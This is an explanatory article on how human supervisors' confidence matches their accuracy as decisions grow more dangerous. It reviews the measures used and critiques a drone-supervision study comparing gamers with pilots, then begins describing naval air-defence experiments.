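# Confidence and accuracy of human supervisors of remote and automated systems as decisions become more dangerous

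## How the match between confidence and accuracy is measured, and why stakes matter

In automation research, a supervisor is a person who watches a machine carry out a task and decides whether to let it continue or to step in. Supervisors include airline pilots for much of a flight, drone crews, control-room staff who help driverless cars out of trouble, operators of naval air-defence systems, and a growing number of people who approve or stop what AI systems propose to do. Nearly all of them act on how sure they feel, leaving the machine alone when they feel sure it is right and taking over when they feel sure it is wrong. Their decisions therefore depend a good deal on whether their confidence matches their accuracy. Psychologists have long studied that match, mostly with quiz questions and faint patterns on screens, but they know much less about decisions in which a mistake could kill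 someone.

### What a supervisor does, and what distance changes

Automation changed the job of aircraft crews from flying by hand to monitoring the systems that fly. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators’ accuracy and confidence of decisions*, argue that this does not necessarily reduce the workload, because the supervisor has to anticipate what the automation will do, notice when it fails and take control in time. They cite two crashes in which this went wrong. The crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which came down in the Florida Everglades, were relying on the autopilot and did not notice that it had disengaged. The crew of Air France 447, in 2009, ignored a working stall warning while iced-up sensors gave them conflicting airspeeds.

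Both crews were on board. A remote operator supervises a machine from elsewhere and sees it only through screens and data links. A pilot in a cockpit can hear the pitch of an engine change or feel a vibration, and either can be an early sign of trouble. The remote operator has only the information that the control station's designers chose to display. Wheatcroft and colleagues add that the aircraft also loses a powerful sensor and processor of information when the pilot is not on board. The screen doesn't show which cues are missing, so a remote operator may have less evidence than a pilot without feeling any less sure. Organizations that operate drones also want each supervisor to watch several aircraft at once, which further reduces the evidence the supervisor can take in about each one.

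### Confidence and trust

Researchers on automation usually write about trust, meaning a person's general willingness to rely on the machine. Confidence here means how sure a person says they are that a particular decision is right. A supervisor may trust an autopilot a great deal after months of good landings and still be only 60% sure that it should land in today's crosswind. Wheatcroft and colleagues make the same distinction. They add that confidence comes from reasoning and trust largely from intuition, which is probably too simple.

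Self-confidence, a person's belief in their own skill at manual control, is a separate concept. The dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* reports four experiments on how operators' trust in automatic controllers and their self-confidence relate to their use of those controllers. People tend to hand over to the automation when they trust it more than themselves, and to keep control when they trust themselves more. Comparing trust with self-confidence therefore helps predict how often someone will step in, but researchers need a rating for each decision to assess whether the person was right to do so on a given occasion.

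Automation bias is a separate failure in which the supervisor follows a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. The supervisor may then report high confidence based only on the machine's recommendation.

### Calibration and resolution

Suppose two supervisors each make ten decisions and get eight right. Supervisor A says "80% sure" every time. Supervisor B says "100% sure" on the eight right decisions and "90% sure" on the two wrong ones.

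A has perfect calibration, which is agreement between the level of confidence and the rate of being right, but A's ratings don't show which two decisions were mistakes. B is far too sure overall but has perfect resolution, which is how well confidence separates a person's right decisions from their wrong ones. Psychologists often call resolution "metacognitive sensitivity", where metacognition means a person's knowledge of their own thinking. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of cases to show that either quality can exist without the other.

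B's poor calibration is easier to repair than A's poor resolution. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, point out that calibration can often be corrected afterwards, while resolution is hard to improve without changing the decision-maker. A manager who knew B's record could treat every "90%" as a warning, but could not correct for A's fault in this way. When B works alone at a console, though, B still feels 90% sure, goes ahead and is wrong.

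Li and Steyvers also modeled how resolution affects a team's accuracy. In their model, a human and an AI each give an answer with a confidence score, and the team uses the answer that is more likely to be right given its score. They tested the model on 4,800 distorted photographs, pairing people's labels with those of 20 versions of image-recognition software. The model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the pairs' actual accuracy. A less accurate partner with better resolution sometimes made the team more accurate, because the decision went to the other member when that member was more likely to be right.

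### The measures

The simplest measure of calibration is the overconfidence gap, which Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, writes as a subtraction:

overconfidence gap = average confidence − share of decisions that were right

The gap for A is 80 − 80, or zero. B's average confidence is 98%, so the gap is 18 points. A negative gap means underconfidence.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. Take a Supervisor C, who says "60%" on five decisions and gets all of them right, then says "100%" on five more and gets only three right. C's average confidence is 80%, C's accuracy is 80%, and the gap is zero, although C was badly off both times. Expected calibration error, a measure common in machine learning, prevents the cancelling. The researcher sorts decisions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence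 and the share right in each bin, and averages those differences, weighting each bin by the number of decisions in it:

expected calibration error = Σ (decisions in bin ÷ all decisions) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

C was 40 points too low in one bin and 40 points too high in the other, so C's error is 40 points. Li and Steyvers had enough data to use ten equal bins when they plotted the calibration of their image software. With twenty or thirty decisions from one person, most of those bins would hold only two or three, and chance alone would make the error look large.

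Both measures require ratings that mean probabilities. Many experiments use looser scales, such as the 1-to-10 scale of Wheatcroft and colleagues, and an 8 on such a scale is not obviously a claim to be right 80% of the time. Resolution needs only the relative size of the ratings. The point-biserial correlation is an ordinary correlation in which one of the variables has just two values, here 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one:

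r = (average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong) ÷ (standard deviation of confidence) × √(share right × share wrong)

Wheatcroft and other researchers at Liverpool use "W-S C-A" for the correlation between confidence and accuracy within one person. Fleming and Lau (2014) object in *How to measure metacognition* that this correlation shifts with a person's overall tendency to give high or low ratings. Someone who never rates a decision highly gets a poor correlation, even if they are good at recognising their own mistakes.

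They prefer the area under the type 2 ROC curve. "Type 2" means that the curve concerns judgements about one's own decisions, and ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection theory. The researcher picks a level of confidence as a cut-off, then calculates the share of right decisions and the share of wrong decisions that reached it. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen right decision carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that every right decision carried more confidence than every wrong one.

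| Supervisor | Overconfidence gap | Expected calibration error | Confidence-accuracy correlation | Area under type 2 ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80% on all ten, eight right | 0 points | 0 points | undefined, as confidence never varies | 0.5 |
| B: 100% on eight right, 90% on two wrong | 18 points | 18 points | 1 | 1 |
| C: 60% on five right; 100% on five, three of them right | 0 points | 40 points | −0.5 | 0.19 |

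The last measure, meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"), accounts for the difficulty of the task. Resolution tends to look worse on hard tasks, whatever the person's insight, because even someone with perfect insight cannot tell good guesses from bad ones if every decision is a guess. Signal detection theory has a measure, d′, of how well someone distinguishes two states of the world, such as hazard and no hazard. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with ideal insight would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. When meta-d′ equals d′, the person uses all the evidence behind their decisions when rating their confidence. Fleming and Lau explain that if the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7, 30% of that evidence is lost in the confidence ratings.

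The correction was incomplete. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed data from 6,912 people and found no current measure that was independent of how well they did the task. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures and found that many depended strongly on task performance, though they depended only weakly on people's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Most also had poor test-retest reliability, meaning that a person's score on one occasion was a poor guide to their score on another. Selecting supervisors by testing their resolution once is therefore risky. Rahnev also found that scores were much noisier when calculated from 50 decisions than from 400. A drone-supervision experiment with seven decisions at each level of danger has far fewer than either.

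### Stakes and difficulty

The stakes of a decision are how much is lost if it is wrong, and its difficulty is how likely people are to get it wrong. In *Measuring Decision Accuracy and Confidence of Mock Air Defence Operators*, Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump (2018) define decision criticality by consequence. An aircraft showing hostile intent calls for a highly critical decision, and a new track appearing on the radar calls for a less critical one. A more critical decision in this sense is not necessarily harder. If an engine is on fire and every instrument agrees, the decision is easy even though the stakes are very high. People may do little better than chance at picking the faster of two equally safe routes that differ by a minute, but a wrong choice loses only that minute.

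Danger and difficulty often rise together, and experimenters do not always separate them. Wheatcroft and colleagues varied the danger of decisions to make them more difficult, reasoning that dangerous decisions can be harder to make. That is reasonable if the aim is a realistic flight, but it means that if confidence falls as danger rises, the cause could be either danger or difficulty. The same is true if the correlation between confidence and accuracy falls, since it tends to be lower on harder tasks anyway.

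### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. The classic studies used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people shifted from overconfidence to underconfidence when they got about 75% of the answers right.

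Many researchers took this as evidence of a flaw in human thinking, such as a tendency to look mainly for evidence that supports an answer already chosen. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argued instead that much of the effect came from how researchers chose questions and calculated their results, and tested this on 130 sets of results. In 95 sets, the researchers had selected the questions in an unspecified or non-random way, which tends to let in too many trick questions. In the other 35, they had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. The overconfidence gap was therefore 9 points for selected questions and 1 point for random ones. Critics had replied to earlier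 findings of this kind that random questions were easier, so Juslin and colleagues also compared hard sets with the same accuracy, 65%. They still found a gap of 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones.

This also matters for experiments on supervisors, because a simulated flight that requires a decision every minute or two is not a random sample of flying. Scenario writers also have good reason to include difficult decisions.

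Some of the remaining hard-easy effect is arithmetic. With two possible answers, the confidence scale starts at 50%, so a group that gets half the questions right cannot appear underconfident, and a group that gets them all right cannot appear overconfident. Random error in how people use the scale therefore makes them look more overconfident on hard questions and more underconfident on easy ones. Luck has the same effect. Suppose a supervisor has exactly an 80% chance of being right on every decision and always says so. If the supervisor gets nine of ten decisions right, they look 10 points underconfident. If they get seven right, they look 10 points overconfident on what appears to be a harder test. Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's results for both problems. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 of a point for every point of accuracy gained. Afterwards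 it fell by 0.20, with a margin of error that included zero.

Merkle turned the argument into a proof. Write d for the share right on a test and f for average confidence. A hard-easy effect is a negative covariance between d and the gap f − d, which means that the gap tends to shrink as accuracy rises. Since

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d),

the effect appears whenever confidence varies with accuracy by less than accuracy itself varies. More exactly, the standard deviation of f, multiplied by the correlation between d and f, has to be smaller than the standard deviation of d. A bored student who clicks through the ratings at random meets that condition. So does a person with perfect calibration on every single question, because of the luck just described. To make the effect disappear from a typical two-answer test, random error in people's ratings would need a variance of about 0.167,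 and published estimates lie between 0.015 and 0.03. Merkle concluded that the effect reveals nothing about how good a judge someone is.

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, answered the early doubts about overconfidence, and the psychologist Gideon Keren wrote in 1997 that there was enough evidence to dismiss the idea that it was entirely a statistical artefact. Juslin and colleagues limited their claim to general knowledge. In a realistic clinical simulation, *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* found nurses overconfident on hard judgements and underconfident on easy ones. The nurses were also less able to tell their right judgements from their wrong ones when the judgements were hard. They were doing something close to their real work, but Merkle's arithmetic applies to them as well,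 so their results do not settle the argument.

*Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* offers another explanation, which requires neither a flaw in reasoning nor an accident of measurement. It models a decision-maker who uses evidence sensibly but does not know how hard the present case is, and so has to average over all the cases it might be. The resulting confidence is too high for hard cases and too low for easy ones, and only the experimenter, who knows which is which, can see the error. This seems the most useful account for thinking about supervisors, because this kind of gap between confidence and accuracy would remain over more decisions, while a gap produced by luck in a short test would disappear. A supervisor who did not know that a case was hard would go on leaving the machine alone when it needed help.

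### When to step in

How much harm misplaced confidence does depends on the stakes, and a short calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that there is a hazard the machine will not handle. Let F be the cost of a needless intervention and M the cost of a missed hazard. To keep things simple, assume that an intervention costs nothing when there really is a hazard, and that it always works. Leaving the machine alone then has an expected loss of p × M, and stepping in has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. Stepping in is better when p × M is the larger, which rearranges to:

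step in when p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a needless intervention carries a loss of 1 and a missed hazard a loss of 99, the threshold for intervening is a 1% probability of a hazard. A supervisor who believes the probability is 0.5% therefore leaves the machine alone. If the true probability is 5%, the expected loss from leaving it alone is 0.05 × 99, or 4.95, while the expected loss from intervening is 0.95 × 1, or 0.95. The misjudgement has made the expected loss more than five times as large as it needed to be.

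If failing to step in when needed and stepping in needlessly are equally harmful, stepping in is justified only when the probability that it is needed exceeds 50%. Confusing a probability of 0.5% with one of 5% doesn't change the supervisor's decision, because both are far below that threshold.

The supervisor in this example was 99.5% sure that all was well and should have been 95% sure. This overconfidence of 4.5 percentage points is half the average that Juslin and colleagues found for selected quiz questions, and it is too small to record on a scale from 1 to 10. As the stakes rise, the errors that matter occur closer to complete certainty, where people also learn slowly from experience. If the true hazard rate is 5%, a supervisor who leaves the machine alone twenty times has a 36% chance of meeting no hazard, and would then probably become more confident.

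The simplifying assumptions matter in real systems. If a remote operator takes over too late to avert more than half of the loss, the threshold in the example rises from 1% to about 2%. With weapons, the deadly error may be to intervene needlessly. For an operator deciding whether to fire on an aircraft that may be an airliner, F could be 99 and M could be 1, and the threshold would be 99%.

In all these cases the stakes change the threshold for acting, but they should not change a supervisor's estimate of the chance of being right, because a warning light is equally reliable whether or not it is connected to something dangerous. The exception is that if high stakes lead a supervisor to look longer or check a second instrument, the new evidence should change both accuracy and confidence.

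Comparing confidence with accuracy means little unless the confidence rating and the accuracy score refer to the same thing. Suppose the chance of a hazard is 5%, and the losses are 1 for a needless intervention and 99 for a missed hazard. Stepping in is the right decision, even though it will prove needless 95% of the time. A supervisor could sensibly be 95% sure that nothing is wrong and also nearly certain that taking over is correct. Scoring decisions by their outcomes would count most of these interventions as errors, while scoring them against the option experts consider best would count them as correct.

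Inferring confidence from behaviour is risky for the same reason. In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (Protte, Fahr and Quevedo, 2020), participants chose how many rounds a surveillance drone should fly over each road junction. The researchers classed those who chose too many as overconfident and those who chose too few as underconfident, and found plenty of both. But someone who chose too many may have judged the odds correctly and minded a loss less. Studies of how reliance on automation changes with risk have the same weakness. Wheatcroft and colleagues cite one from 2010 in which people relied on automation less when the risk was high, and another from 2011 in which people facing high risk preferred an automated tool to a human helper. Reliance ought to change with the stakes, so neither result shows whether people's confidence had diverged from their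 accuracy.

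## A drone-supervision experiment with three levels of danger

By the mid-2010s, armed forces needed more drone pilots than they could train. The US Air Force had begun teaching recruits with little or no flying experience, and some researchers suggested recruiting people who play a lot of video games. A drone operator, much like a gamer, works towards a goal through screens and hand controls, with limited information. Gamers also aren't used to judging an aircraft by sound and vibration, which don't reach a remote operator. Wheatcroft and colleagues compared gamers with pilots on a simulated drone flight that included decisions at three levels of danger. They measured both confidence and accuracy because they had found no earlier research on whether the two matched in drone supervisors.

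### The flight

Sixty people took part, 51 men and nine women, in four groups of 15. The professional pilots were airline pilots, military pilots or flying instructors. The private pilots came from flying clubs in North West England. The researchers recruited the gamers through the University of Liverpool, along with a control group of people who neither flew nor played video games.

All participants watched the same 33-minute recording of a simulated civilian cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. The aircraft handled like a small training plane, and software called the Executive could fly it and make some higher-level decisions on its own. Participants saw four displays: the view from a forward-facing camera, a moving map with the planned route, the six basic flight instruments, and a panel with information such as the remaining fuel and the state of communications with air traffic control.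 Some messages on the panel were coloured red, orange or green according to their urgency.

The flight had seven phases, from taxiing to landing, and each phase contained one event at each of the three levels of danger. This spread the seven decisions at each level over the whole flight, so the effects of tiredness or practice could not easily be mistaken for an effect of danger. At each event the recording paused, and participants had 45 seconds to choose one of three options, which always included leaving the automation in control and taking over to fly manually. They then rated their confidence from 1 ("not at all confident") to 10 ("extremely confident").

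A decision counted as right if it matched the option that two drone-pilot experts had agreed was the best of the three. Participants rated how sure they were that they had picked the best option, so it is fair to compare their confidence with their scores. However, all wrong answers were scored the same, whether the choice was a sensible second-best or one that would have destroyed the aircraft.

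### Results at each level of danger

The table gives the averages for all 60 people. The percentages treat a rating of 8 as 80% sure.

| Danger | Right, out of 7 | Total confidence, out of 70 | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Confidence-accuracy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.10 | 56.55 | 73% | 81% | 8 points | 0.40 |
| Medium | 5.33 | 55.98 | 76% | 80% | 4 points | 0.23 |
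| High | 4.32 | 52.37 | 62% | 75% | 13 points | 0.07 |

Accuracy and confidence were both clearly lower at high danger than at the other two levels, while the small differences between low and medium danger could easily have arisen by chance. The correlation between confidence and accuracy fell with each increase in danger. The evidence is strongest for the fall from low to high danger. The fall from medium to high was only just statistically significant, and the fall from low to medium narrowly missed significance.

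If confidence ratings follow a bell curve, the correlations of 0.40 at low danger and 0.07 at high danger convert to areas of about 0.76 and 0.54 under the type 2 ROC curve. This means that a supervisor who made one right and one wrong decision would be more confident in the right one about three times in four at low danger, but only 54% of the time at high danger. If an employer had a second person check the decisions that a supervisor felt least sure about, this would catch a good share of the mistakes at low danger, but at high danger it would do little better than checking decisions at random.

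### How overconfident people were

The overconfidence gaps in the table are rough, because the ratings were not percentages. A rating of 1 could mean a 10% chance of being right, no chance, or a pure guess, which with three options would be right a third of the time. If 10 means 100% and the steps between ratings are equal, the gaps become 6, 2 and 10 points when 1 means 0%, and 13, 9 and 20 points when 1 means 33%.

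Participants appear overconfident at every level of danger on all three readings, and most overconfident at high danger. But the readings assume that the steps on the scale are equal and that a 10 means certainty. Someone who uses 8 to mean "more likely than not" may not be overconfident at all. The change between levels is a little safer to interpret than the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy at any one level. From low to high danger, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, while the average confidence rating fell by 0.6 of a point on the scale. Confidence kept pace with accuracy only if each point on the scale represented almost 19 percentage points. That is possible if participants used only the top few points of the scale, but otherwise their overconfidence grew.

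The supervisors' confidence fell as danger increased, though probably not far enough. The effect of danger on confidence was at least as consistent from person to person as its effect on accuracy.

### Danger or difficulty

Wheatcroft and colleagues deliberately made the high-danger decisions harder too, so difficulty alone could explain the growth in overconfidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy was smallest at medium danger, where accuracy was highest, and largest at high danger, where accuracy was lowest. This pattern is the hard-easy effect, which need not mean that people's judgement is flawed. Equally hard decisions without danger might have produced the same 13-point gap.

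Difficulty may also explain the fall in the correlation, but some of the results don't fit this explanation well. Between low and medium danger, the correlation dropped from 0.40 to 0.23 although accuracy rose slightly. The control group did only slightly better on the low-danger decisions than on the high-danger ones, with 4.27 and 4.13 right out of seven, yet their correlation fell from 0.34 to −0.10. That fall is about three times its standard error, the amount by which chance would typically shift such a difference. The gamers' accuracy fell the most of any group, from 5.40 right to 4.13, but their correlation rose a little.

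These are weak hints that danger might affect resolution through something other than difficulty. Each group had only 15 people, and the researchers' tests found no significant sign that danger affected the groups differently. With twelve correlations to compare, some pairs are also likely not to fit the pattern just by chance.

The choice of events could also explain these results. The experiment had 60 participants but only seven events at each level, and everyone faced the same seven. If five of the high-danger events were as easy as the average event at the lower levels, and only 30% of people got the other two right, those two would account for the whole fall in accuracy. If those two were also misleading, so that people felt sure of the wrong answer, they would have lowered the correlation too. Juslin and colleagues found that the choice of questions affects results in this way in general-knowledge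 tests. The published averages combine all seven events at each level, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the same thing happened here.

Wheatcroft and colleagues took the fall in the correlation as confirming that they had classified the events' danger correctly. This is circular, because the classification was supposed to explain the fall. Asking participants to rate how dangerous each event seemed would have been a better check. The choice of events matters all the more because Adams-White, one of the drone study's authors, found that accuracy rose with criticality in naval experiments (*Measuring the Decision Accuracy and Decision Confidence of Air Defence Operators*, thesis, 2019).

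### Correlations from seven decisions

A correlation calculated from seven decisions is very noisy. Even if confidence and accuracy were unrelated, chance would give some participants strongly positive correlations and others strongly negative ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.41. The actual standard deviations were between 0.44 and 0.46, so most of the variation between participants was probably noise. We can learn almost nothing about a participant from their correlation at one level of danger.

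Averaging over 60 people removes much of the noise. The average is 0.40 at low danger, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.11, and 0.07 at high danger, with a margin of about 0.12. The high-danger average could be zero, but the two averages are clearly different. The evidence for an effect of danger is stronger than the paper suggests. The paper reports a probability of 0.016 that chance alone would produce differences this large between the three levels, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a probability of about 0.0006.

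The correlation is undefined for a person who gets all seven decisions right, or gives all seven the same rating, because the formula then divides zero by zero. If every decision at a given danger level had that level's average chance of being right, about seven of the 60 participants would have got all seven right at low danger, and about two at high danger. Yet the analysis included a value for every person at every level, so the researchers either had no such cases or filled in the missing values in a way they did not report. Entering zeros would have lowered the averages more at low danger than at high danger, which would have hidden part of the fall in the correlation and could not have created it.

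The formula also multiplies by the square root of the product of two shares, the share of decisions that were right and the share that were wrong. This factor is larger when the two shares are closer to equal. With the same separation between confidence in right and wrong decisions, the correlation would therefore be about 9% higher at high danger than at low danger. So the drop in the share of right decisions does not explain the fall in the correlation.

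Seven decisions per person are also far too few for meta-d′, so the experiment could not have used it to allow for difficulty.

### Gamers and pilots

Wheatcroft and colleagues concluded that gamers could be a useful source of drone supervisors, particularly because they were "least likely to exhibit overconfidence in decision judgements". The table shows the evidence for the four groups.

| Group | Average age | Right at low danger, out of 7 | Right at high danger, out of 7 | Gap at low danger | Gap at high danger | Correlation at low danger | Correlation at high danger |
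|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 39 | 4.27 | 4.13 | 9 points | 8 points | 0.34 | −0.10 |
| Gamers | 22 | 5.40 | 4.13 | 8 points | 19 points | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Private pilots | 45 | 5.27 | 4.33 | 3 points | 11 points | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Professional pilots | 46 | 5.47 | 4.67 | 12 points | 15 points | 0.57 | 0.04 |

The claim is based on the correlations. The gamers' correlation was 0.21 at low danger, 0.22 at medium and 0.27 at high, while every other group's fell to around zero. But a correlation measures resolution, and a supervisor with good resolution can still be much too confident, like Supervisor B in the earlier example.

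At high danger, gamers' average confidence was 78% but they got only 59% of the decisions right, a gap of 19 points and the largest of the four groups. Over all 21 decisions, the gap was about 12 points for gamers, 11 for professional pilots, 6 for controls and 3 for private pilots, so gamers were, if anything, among the most overconfident. This ranking is also too uncertain to show which group was least overconfident. The difference of 11 points between gamers and controls at high danger is only about as large as its standard error, assuming that confidence and accuracy varied independently from person to person.

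The narrower claim that gamers kept their resolution under danger when others lost it has somewhat more support but is still unproven. Wheatcroft and colleagues tested whether the effect of danger on the correlation differed between groups, and found that differences of the size they saw would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. At high danger, the gamers' correlation was 0.23 higher than the professional pilots', a difference of about one and a half standard errors. An experiment with the same seven decisions would need about 55 people in each group to reliably detect a real difference of that size.

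The gamers' correlation was also steady partly because it started as the lowest of the four at low danger. Only one column of the table supports choosing gamers for their resolution. When Wheatcroft and colleagues calculated one correlation for each person over all 21 decisions, private pilots had the highest at 0.34, followed by gamers at 0.30, professional pilots at 0.26 and controls at 0.23, and again the groups did not differ significantly.

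Any advantage the gamers had might be due to their age. They were 22 years old on average and their ages varied little, while the other groups averaged between 39 and 46. The gamers may also have known the software. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?*, they had experience of flight simulation, and the researchers had built the view from the aircraft with Microsoft's flight simulator, FSX.

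Some press reports went well beyond the paper. The London Economic reported that gamers had outperformed qualified pilots in a series of risky tasks. At high danger the gamers averaged 4.13 correct decisions, the same as people who had never flown or gamed, and fewer than either group of pilots. The differences in accuracy between the four groups were small enough to be due to chance, so the pilots did not clearly outperform the gamers either. Wheatcroft was more careful, telling Smithsonian magazine that there was not enough research to be confident about recruiting people for particular skills.

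The groups differed most clearly in confidence. Over the whole flight, professional pilots averaged 8.6 on the ten-point scale and gamers 8.2, both significantly higher than the controls' 7.0. Flying or gaming experience seems to make people surer of their decisions, but in this experiment it did not make them reliably more accurate. Adams-White later found that regular gamers were more confident than other people in naval air-defence tasks but no more accurate, and called this overconfidence.

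Gamers may still have skills that a drone operator needs. Wheatcroft and colleagues cite a 2009 US Air Force Research Laboratory study in which gamers controlled and landed a drone about as well as professional pilots, and both groups did better than people with neither background. John Fields, a drone instructor interviewed by Smithsonian magazine, also thought gamers were typically better at handling the onboard sensors, though he preferred pilots for larger aircraft. These skills are mostly hand-eye coordination, and someone who lands a drone well may be a poor judge of when to take over from its autopilot.

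### Leaving the aircraft to the automation

Wheatcroft and colleagues also reported that people were much more confident when they left the aircraft to the automation than when they took over, with average confidence scores of 38.34 for automated decisions and 16.34 for manual ones. They saw this as a possible sign of overconfidence in automation and as some support for automation bias.

These scores are totals, however, and there appear to have been more automated decisions than manual ones. At high danger, the automated total (37.50) and the manual total (14.87) add up to 52.37, exactly the total confidence for all seven decisions. The totals also add up for each of the four groups at high danger and for three of the four at low danger. For the gamers at low danger, they are off by less than a point.

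The paper doesn't give the number of decisions of each kind, but it can be inferred from the scale, which allows at most 10 points per decision. At low danger, the professional pilots averaged 43.60 points on automated decisions, which requires at least five decisions, and 19.20 on manual ones, which requires at least two. Since there were seven decisions in all, the split must have been five automated and two manual if it was the same for everyone. Similar reasoning gives the same split at high danger. Dividing the totals by these numbers removes the large difference.

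| Danger | Automated: total | Automated: per decision | Manual: total | Manual: per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.18 | 7.8 | 17.20 | 8.6 |
| High | 37.50 | 7.5 | 14.87 | 7.4 |

People were therefore somewhat surer of the manual decisions than the automated ones at low danger, and about equally sure of both at high danger. This is an inference from the published tables, and it depends on the split between manual and automated decisions being nearly the same for everyone. The standard deviations suggest that it was, because they imply that people with a high total for one kind of decision tended to have a high total for the other, with a correlation of about 0.7 at low danger and 0.5 at high danger. If some people had made more manual decisions than others, they would instead have had higher manual totals and lower automated totals.

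A fixed split would be odd if the totals reflected participants' choices, because participants disagreed with the experts on about 30% of decisions and so presumably with each other. The researchers probably sorted the events into manual and automated themselves, perhaps by the experts' best answer. In that case, a person's confidence in an "automated" decision may sometimes be confidence in a choice to take over. The figures would then not measure how sure people feel when they leave the machine alone, which researchers need to know to study automation bias.

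One result still holds because it compares decisions of the same kind. Confidence in manual decisions fell by 1.2 points per decision from low to high danger, which was significant even after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Confidence in automated decisions fell by only 0.3 points, which was not significant after the correction. The two manual events at each level therefore account for more than half of the total fall in confidence. According to one passage in the paper's discussion, danger increased confidence in manual decisions, but the tables show a decrease in all four groups.

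This has at least two possible explanations. Danger may make people less sure about taking control themselves while barely changing their confidence in the machine, which would be worrying if they then failed to intervene. Or the two manual events at high danger may have been harder than the two at low danger, in which case feeling less sure was sensible. Separate accuracy scores for manual and automated decisions would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper does not report them. Even those scores would reflect the particular events more than manual control in general, because there were only two manual events at each level.

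### Choosing supervisors by personality

Before the flight, participants filled in questionnaires on personality and how they make decisions. People who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and be easily upset, were less confident in their decisions (a correlation of −0.42). More conscientious people were more confident (0.37). Wheatcroft and colleagues suggested choosing operators who are low in neuroticism and high in conscientiousness.

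None of the questionnaire scores was significantly related to accuracy, though. An organization that followed this advice would get more confident supervisors, but nothing in the data suggests that they would be right more often. The added confidence could even be harmful, since the participants already seemed too confident on average.

Wheatcroft and colleagues also recommended people who tolerate ambiguity well. They had a better reason for this recommendation, because such people had higher correlations between confidence and accuracy. But the relationship was weak, at 0.30, and it was one of 27 they could examine with nine questionnaire scores and three outcomes. One or two of the 27 would be expected to look significant by chance.

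Confidence is also a poor basis for selecting supervisors. People who were more confident over the whole flight got slightly more decisions right, but differences in confidence accounted for only about 7% of the differences in accuracy.

### A flight with nothing at stake

Participants knew that no aircraft was in the air. They lost nothing by choosing badly, and their choices could not change the flight, which was a recording. "High danger" therefore meant that the event would have been dangerous on a real flight. The experiment can show how people judge decisions about dangerous situations, but not how fear or responsibility affects their judgment. Wheatcroft suggested to Smithsonian magazine that gamers might benefit from never having felt the fear that can come with real flying, since emotions sometimes interfere with good decisions. That may be true, but participants in this experiment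 had little reason to be afraid.

The recording also stopped whenever a decision was needed, listed the options and allowed 45 seconds to choose. Real supervisors have to notice for themselves that something is wrong, often after a long period in which nothing has happened, and if they miss it they may feel sure that all is well. The crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, for example, got no such prompt when their autopilot disengaged. The experiment did not measure this kind of misplaced confidence. Its participants always knew there was a decision to make, which should have made it easier for them to doubt themselves.

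Wheatcroft and colleagues acknowledged that their results apply only to settings where people know the consequences are not real. They proposed a follow-up in which researchers would tell one group that it was supervising an actual drone. If all groups faced the same events, the difficulty would be the same, so any difference between that group and the others would come from the stakes.

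## Naval air-defence experiments in which accuracy rose with criticality

Three members of the team behind the drone experiment ran a similar one on naval air defence and got the opposite result for accuracy. People were least accurate when little was at stake and most accurate when a mistake could have led to deaths. One of the three, Adams-White, then ran several more versions of the experiment for a doctoral thesis, one of them with serving Royal Navy officers.

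### The radar task

In a warship's operations room, the crew track nearby aircraft and decide how to respond to them. Adams-White and colleagues recruited 60 people with no naval experience at the University of Liverpool and gave them the role of principal warfare officer, the main decision-maker in that room. In the scenario, their ship was enforcing a no-fly zone for the United Nations. A simulated radar screen showed the zone, a coastline, a border and the lane that civil aircraft use. Three aircraft crossed the screen. One kept to the lane, one turned towards the ship and then flew away, and one kept approaching the ship.

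The scenario contained 30 events that called for a decision. At each one, participants had 20 seconds to tick one of three options in a booklet and rate their confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("extremely confident"). As in the drone study, a decision counted as right if it matched the option that experts had chosen as the best. The experts were former holders of air-warfare posts in the navy. They also sorted the events into three levels of criticality, with ten events at each. Adams-White gives an example of each:

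- Low: a civil aircraft continues along its lane and starts to cross the no-fly zone.
- Medium: an unidentified aircraft is flying at 15,000 feet, an unusual height.
- High: a ground-attack fighter keeps closing on the ships and shows hostile intent.

The researchers did not tell participants how critical each event was. Any effect of criticality therefore came from what participants saw on the screen and how they interpreted it.

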